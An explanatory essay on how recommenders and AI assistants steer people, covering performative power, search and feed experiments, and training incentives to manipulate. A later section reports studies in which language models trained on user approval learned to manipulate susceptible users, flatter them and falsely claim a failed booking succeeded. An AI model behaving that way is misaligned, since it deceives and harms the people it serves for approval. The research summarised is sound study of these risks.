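Generative AI has made some kinds of content so cheap to produce that people can profit without attracting much of an audience. Deezer, a music-streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks made up only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of such tracks were fraudulent, which usually means someone used software to play them and collect royalties.

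If AI-generated tracks get 2% of streams and 85% of those streams are fraudulent, about 0.3% of all streams are real people listening to AI-generated music. On a service that divides a fixed pool of royalties according to streams, the fraudulent 1.7% would reduce what musicians with real listeners earn, unless the service detected the fraud.

We can't tell from the upload figures alone why people uploaded the tracks. Some may have done it for fun, or hoped to find real listeners. But a flood of uploads is what we would expect from Yao and colleagues' model when production costs fall. In the earlier example with equal exposure, cutting the cost of a video from 1 unit to a tenth of a unit would raise each creator's output from 25 videos to 250, while the total attention they share would not increase.

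Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. This makes it harder for uploaders to reach real listeners, but it does little to deter uploaders who play the tracks with software, because the software doesn't need recommendations to find them. Deezer can remove their incentive only by identifying the fake streams and refusing to pay for them.

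## Measuring how far AI systems steer people

When X hid its 30 best-paid accounts from 3% of its users, it measured a small part of its influence over those users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) used this kind of measurement to define a platform's power in general in *Performative Power*. They wanted to compare platforms' power without first deciding which market each competes in, a decision regulators find hard when a platform serves viewers, creators and advertisers at once.

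### A definition of power over participants

Suppose a platform has *N* participants. Let *z*(*u*) be the data on participant *u* as things stand, and *z*(*u*, *f*) the data there would be if the platform took action *f*, such as deploying a different ranking algorithm. The platform's performative power is

*P* = highest value, over all available actions *f*, of (1/*N*) Σ E[distance from *z*(*u*) to *z*(*u*, *f*)]

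where E means the expected value and the sum covers all participants.

Whoever applies the definition chooses the participants, the data and the measure of distance. Suppose a new ranking would make half of a video platform's viewers watch six more minutes of political video a day and the other half six fewer. Average viewing would not change, but the platform's performative power would be at least six minutes, because the formula uses the size of each change, regardless of direction. Any action researchers can test gives a lower limit like this, since the platform's most influential action must have at least as large an effect.

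Performative power, *P*, limits what an optimiser can gain by steering. If the optimiser simply fits its rule to existing records, its performative risk will be at most 4*LP* above that of the performatively optimal rule, where *L* is the most the loss can change when someone's data move by one unit. No rule can move the population further than *P* from where it is now, so the populations under any two rules are at most 2*P* apart, and a rule's loss differs by at most 2*LP* between them. The fitted rule does at least as well as the optimal one on the existing records. After deployment, the fitted rule's loss can be at most 2*LP* higher than it was on those records, and the optimal rule's loss at most 2*LP* lower.

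Suppose the bank whose interest rates affect whether borrowers repay uses the stable rule, θ = 0.143, and could choose any θ from 0 to 0.25. Moving to θ = 0 would have the largest effect, changing whether 4.3% of borrowers repay. With *P* = 0.043 and *L* = 0.5, the limit is 0.086, but the bank would gain only 0.0046 by moving to the optimal rule. There is little to gain from steering when *P* is very low, but the gain may be large or small when *P* is high.

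Hardt and colleagues also show how alternatives reduce this power. In the earlier loan example, approval was worth $1,000 and applicants would buy up to 50 points at $20 each. If a credit union offered them a loan worth $800 whatever their score, the first lender's loan would be worth only $200 more, and applicants would buy at most 10 points. In equilibrium, two interchangeable lenders have no power to make applicants do more, because each already uses the lowest cut-off at which it doesn't lose money. Personalisation increases a lender's power because a separate requirement for each applicant could push all of them to their limit, whereas a single cut-off affects only those near it.

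The result for two lenders assumes that people switch for the slightest advantage. A creator whose followers are all on one platform can't do that.

### Rearranging search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for demoting rival shopping-comparison services in search results and displaying its own in prominent boxes. The case raised the question of how far a search engine can redirect people by rearranging a page. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this without Google's help. They gave 85 people a browser extension that, for each search, randomly left the results alone or made one of six changes. It could swap two of the top three results, hide the shopping boxes alone or together with the advertisements, or combine hiding with a swap.

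The extension recorded about 57,000 searches over five months, nearly all on Google. The top result normally got 43% of clicks. Its share fell to 24% when the extension swapped it with the second result, and fell by 27 percentage points when it was swapped with the third. The search engine's performative power over clicks on the top result was therefore at least 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the top result |
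|---|---|
| Result moves down one place | 44% |
| Shopping box appears | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box appear | 44% |
| Shopping box appears and result moves down one place | 53% |
| Advertisements and shopping box appear and result moves down one place | 66% |

The first row covers all the Google searches. The other rows cover only searches that would normally show a shopping box, about 3% of the total, so those figures are less precise.

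Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. A search engine that re-ranked results by clicks would therefore tend to keep whatever order it started with, which makes each of these orders close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, since Google's top choice got more clicks when shown first than the other results did when shown first.

The participants were people the researchers knew and trusted, so they may not be typical. The experiment also measured the effect of occasional changes that people apparently didn't notice. If a search engine put worse results first every time, users might learn to scroll down or go elsewhere. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because the changes made the results worse.

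### Feeds and political attitudes

Political attitudes should be harder to change than clicks, which take little effort and can be habitual. The first large experiments on feeds found no significant change in attitudes. During the 2020 American election campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a reverse-chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. After three months, their political knowledge and polarisation had not changed significantly.

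Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, worked on the same collaboration with Meta. For 23,377 people, they compared the normal feed with one that showed less from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The share of such content fell from about 54% to 36%. People partly made up for this by engaging with what remained at a higher rate. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. A third experiment, which removed reshared posts, also left political attitudes unchanged, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

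Experiments on X have had different results. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues gave 1,256 American users a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. For a week, the extension either pushed flagged posts down the feed or added more of them.

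People who saw 91% fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw 23% more were 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error run from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees. The researchers compare the effects to about three years of the long-run growth in American partisan hostility, but they ran the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so they can't say how long the effects lasted. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the final survey.

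Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm X itself was using. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

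Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off changed the same index by only 0.02 standard deviations. This estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the effect of switching the feed on. Neither switching it on nor switching it off changed party allegiance or hostility between the parties.

A likely reason for the asymmetry is that people who tried the algorithm began to follow conservative activists it had shown them. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Switching off the algorithm doesn't undo those follows. This could also explain why the Meta experiments found no effect, since their participants had already been using ranked feeds. However, only 24% of the X users had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that setting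 may react differently for reasons the researchers couldn't observe.

The studies also changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all content from like-minded sources, including family news, and most of what replaced it came from politically neutral sources. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts they expected to do the most harm. The results also depend on which outcome is measured. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* objects that survey measures of stable attitudes rarely change in response to short-term changes in a product. This fits the finding on X that opinions about current events shifted but party loyalty did not.

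Limited precision may explain some of the disagreement. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each attitude, and Gauthier and colleagues found an effect of 0.12. A slightly weaker effect on Facebook could have gone undetected.

### Whether training will find ways to change people

These experiments measure how a ranking affects people, whether or not the platform benefits. An optimiser steers people only if changing them improves its score, and it might learn to do this without any engineer intending it.

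Suppose one version of a recommender gets clicks on 60% of its suggestions every week. Another gets 58% in the first week but narrows its users' tastes, and gets 66% by the third. Training that rewards only the next click does not reward either version for changing its users. But if engineers run both for three weeks and keep the one with the better final figures, they will keep the second version, which changed its users.

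In 2020 Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They gave simulated learners a choice between a larger reward now and a smaller one that would improve their situation in the next round. Learners trained only on immediate reward would normally take the larger one. But when an outer training loop repeatedly copied the best-performing learners, some learned to give up immediate reward to improve the next round. As a remedy, the researchers proposed moving learners between environments so that none benefits from the changes it caused.

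In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied recommenders that plan ahead. In simulations, recommenders trained for long-term engagement shifted users' preferences towards ones that were easier to satisfy. The researchers trained a model to predict such shifts from past data, then penalised the recommender for causing shifts unlike those under policies they considered safe. The penalty reduced manipulation in simulation, but using it requires someone to decide which policies are safe.

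That decision is difficult because people's standards can change along with their tastes. Suppose a viewer rates a month of science videos at 6 and a month of conspiracy videos at 2, but after one month of conspiracy videos would rate each further month of them at 9. A system judged by the viewer's ratings at the time would score 72 over a year of science videos and 2 + 11 × 9 = 101 over a year of conspiracy videos. The conspiracy videos would score 24 if judged by the viewer's original ratings.

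Using the original ratings throughout would avoid this incentive, but the system would then get no credit for helping someone acquire a taste they would be glad to have. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of setting the standard and found that each either could reward unwelcome influence or could make the system too cautious to be useful.

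Williams, Carroll and colleagues moved from recommenders to chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on approval from simulated users, which were themselves language models. Some of the models encouraged harmful habits in users who rewarded encouragement, or said a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models could learn to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. Filtering out bad responses during training helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

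This shows that ordinary training on feedback can teach a model to manipulate people when manipulation earns approval. The result can't be used to estimate how often real people would approve, because the researchers designed some of the simulated users to be susceptible.

Evidence from real users is less direct. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, because it flattered people too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes together had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Training on real feedback can therefore contribute to unintended behaviour. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, and the episode doesn't show that the flattery changed anyone's beliefs.

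Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested that effect in experiments with 1,604 people (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). Those who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the advice more highly and were more willing to use the system again. Real users can therefore reward a system for responses that change them for the worse. The researchers chose the flattering responses themselves, so the experiments don't test whether training would produce them.

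In 2026 Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* reports that fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this risk. The researchers measured potential harm, because they assessed the conversations and not what happened to people afterwards. With more than a billion people using AI, even a rate this low could mean a large number of such conversations.

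### From influence to large-scale steering

The prediction that AI systems will steer whole populations depends on four claims being true of the same system: it can influence people, its objective rewards doing so, it can learn how during training, and people do not adapt in response.

Randomised experiments have moved clicks, emotions and opinions about current events, so some systems can move people at least a little. The measured shifts are small, though. One was 2 degrees in 100, and the Meta experiments found none. Cunningham, in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, puts the effect in the Meta experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise in American polarisation of 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. But these experiments changed one person's feed for a short time and left the feeds of their friends and family alone. Cunningham, a former economist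 at Facebook and Twitter, thinks the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than such experiments would measure. An effect of 0.03 would then become 0.3 to 0.6, roughly a quarter to a half of the rise.

Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation. It had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and other countries have not seen a similar increase. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, and Milli and colleagues also point out that experiments on individual users' attitudes miss any effect that works through creators.

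It is less clear that objectives reward changing people's minds. X's algorithm raised engagement among people who switched to it, but their more conservative opinions may not have caused the increase. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes when they changed people's exposure to hostile posts, and hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. If colder feelings towards the other party don't raise engagement, an algorithm that produces them is doing so as a side effect rather than steering.

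Provoking a reaction can raise engagement without changing anyone's mind. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, describes research suggesting that users reply to posts they disagree with, which leads X to promote those posts. The link between influence and reward is better supported for assistants that learn from ratings, since Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the advice that had hardened their views.

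Whether training can teach an AI system to steer people depends on the system. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) note in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that most recommenders learn to predict the next click or purchase. Methods that plan for long-term results remain largely experimental, partly because the relevant feedback is sparse and arrives late. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that most of today's recommenders are not trained to find ways to change people. But companies also choose between versions by comparing their results, which is the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues warned about. The longer those comparisons last, the more they can favour a version that changes its users. Language models can learn to steer people with less long-term planning, because a flattering answer can earn approval at once. In laboratory experiments, algorithms trained on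 records of people's choices found reward schedules that biased how people chose.

People are unlikely to resist an influence they don't notice. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. When people do notice, they often respond. Nearly half of the participants in the music-player study said they tried to influence their recommendations, and complaints about flattery led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update within days.

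People can also leave. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit through a browser extension. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Some may have disliked the extension itself rather than the new rankings, and people can remove an extension much more easily than they can leave a platform where their friends are. Leaving protects people only if they can tell they are worse off, and those who received flattering advice thought it had served them well.

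A platform could test directly whether its training steers people. It could train one version of its system as usual and regularly move a second version between groups of users, as Krueger and colleagues proposed. The second version then couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. After a year, the platform would compare how far each version's users had changed. If the first version's users changed more in ways that raised its score, its training would have rewarded steering. If both versions' users changed equally, the change would more likely come from a side effect of the rankings or an outside cause.
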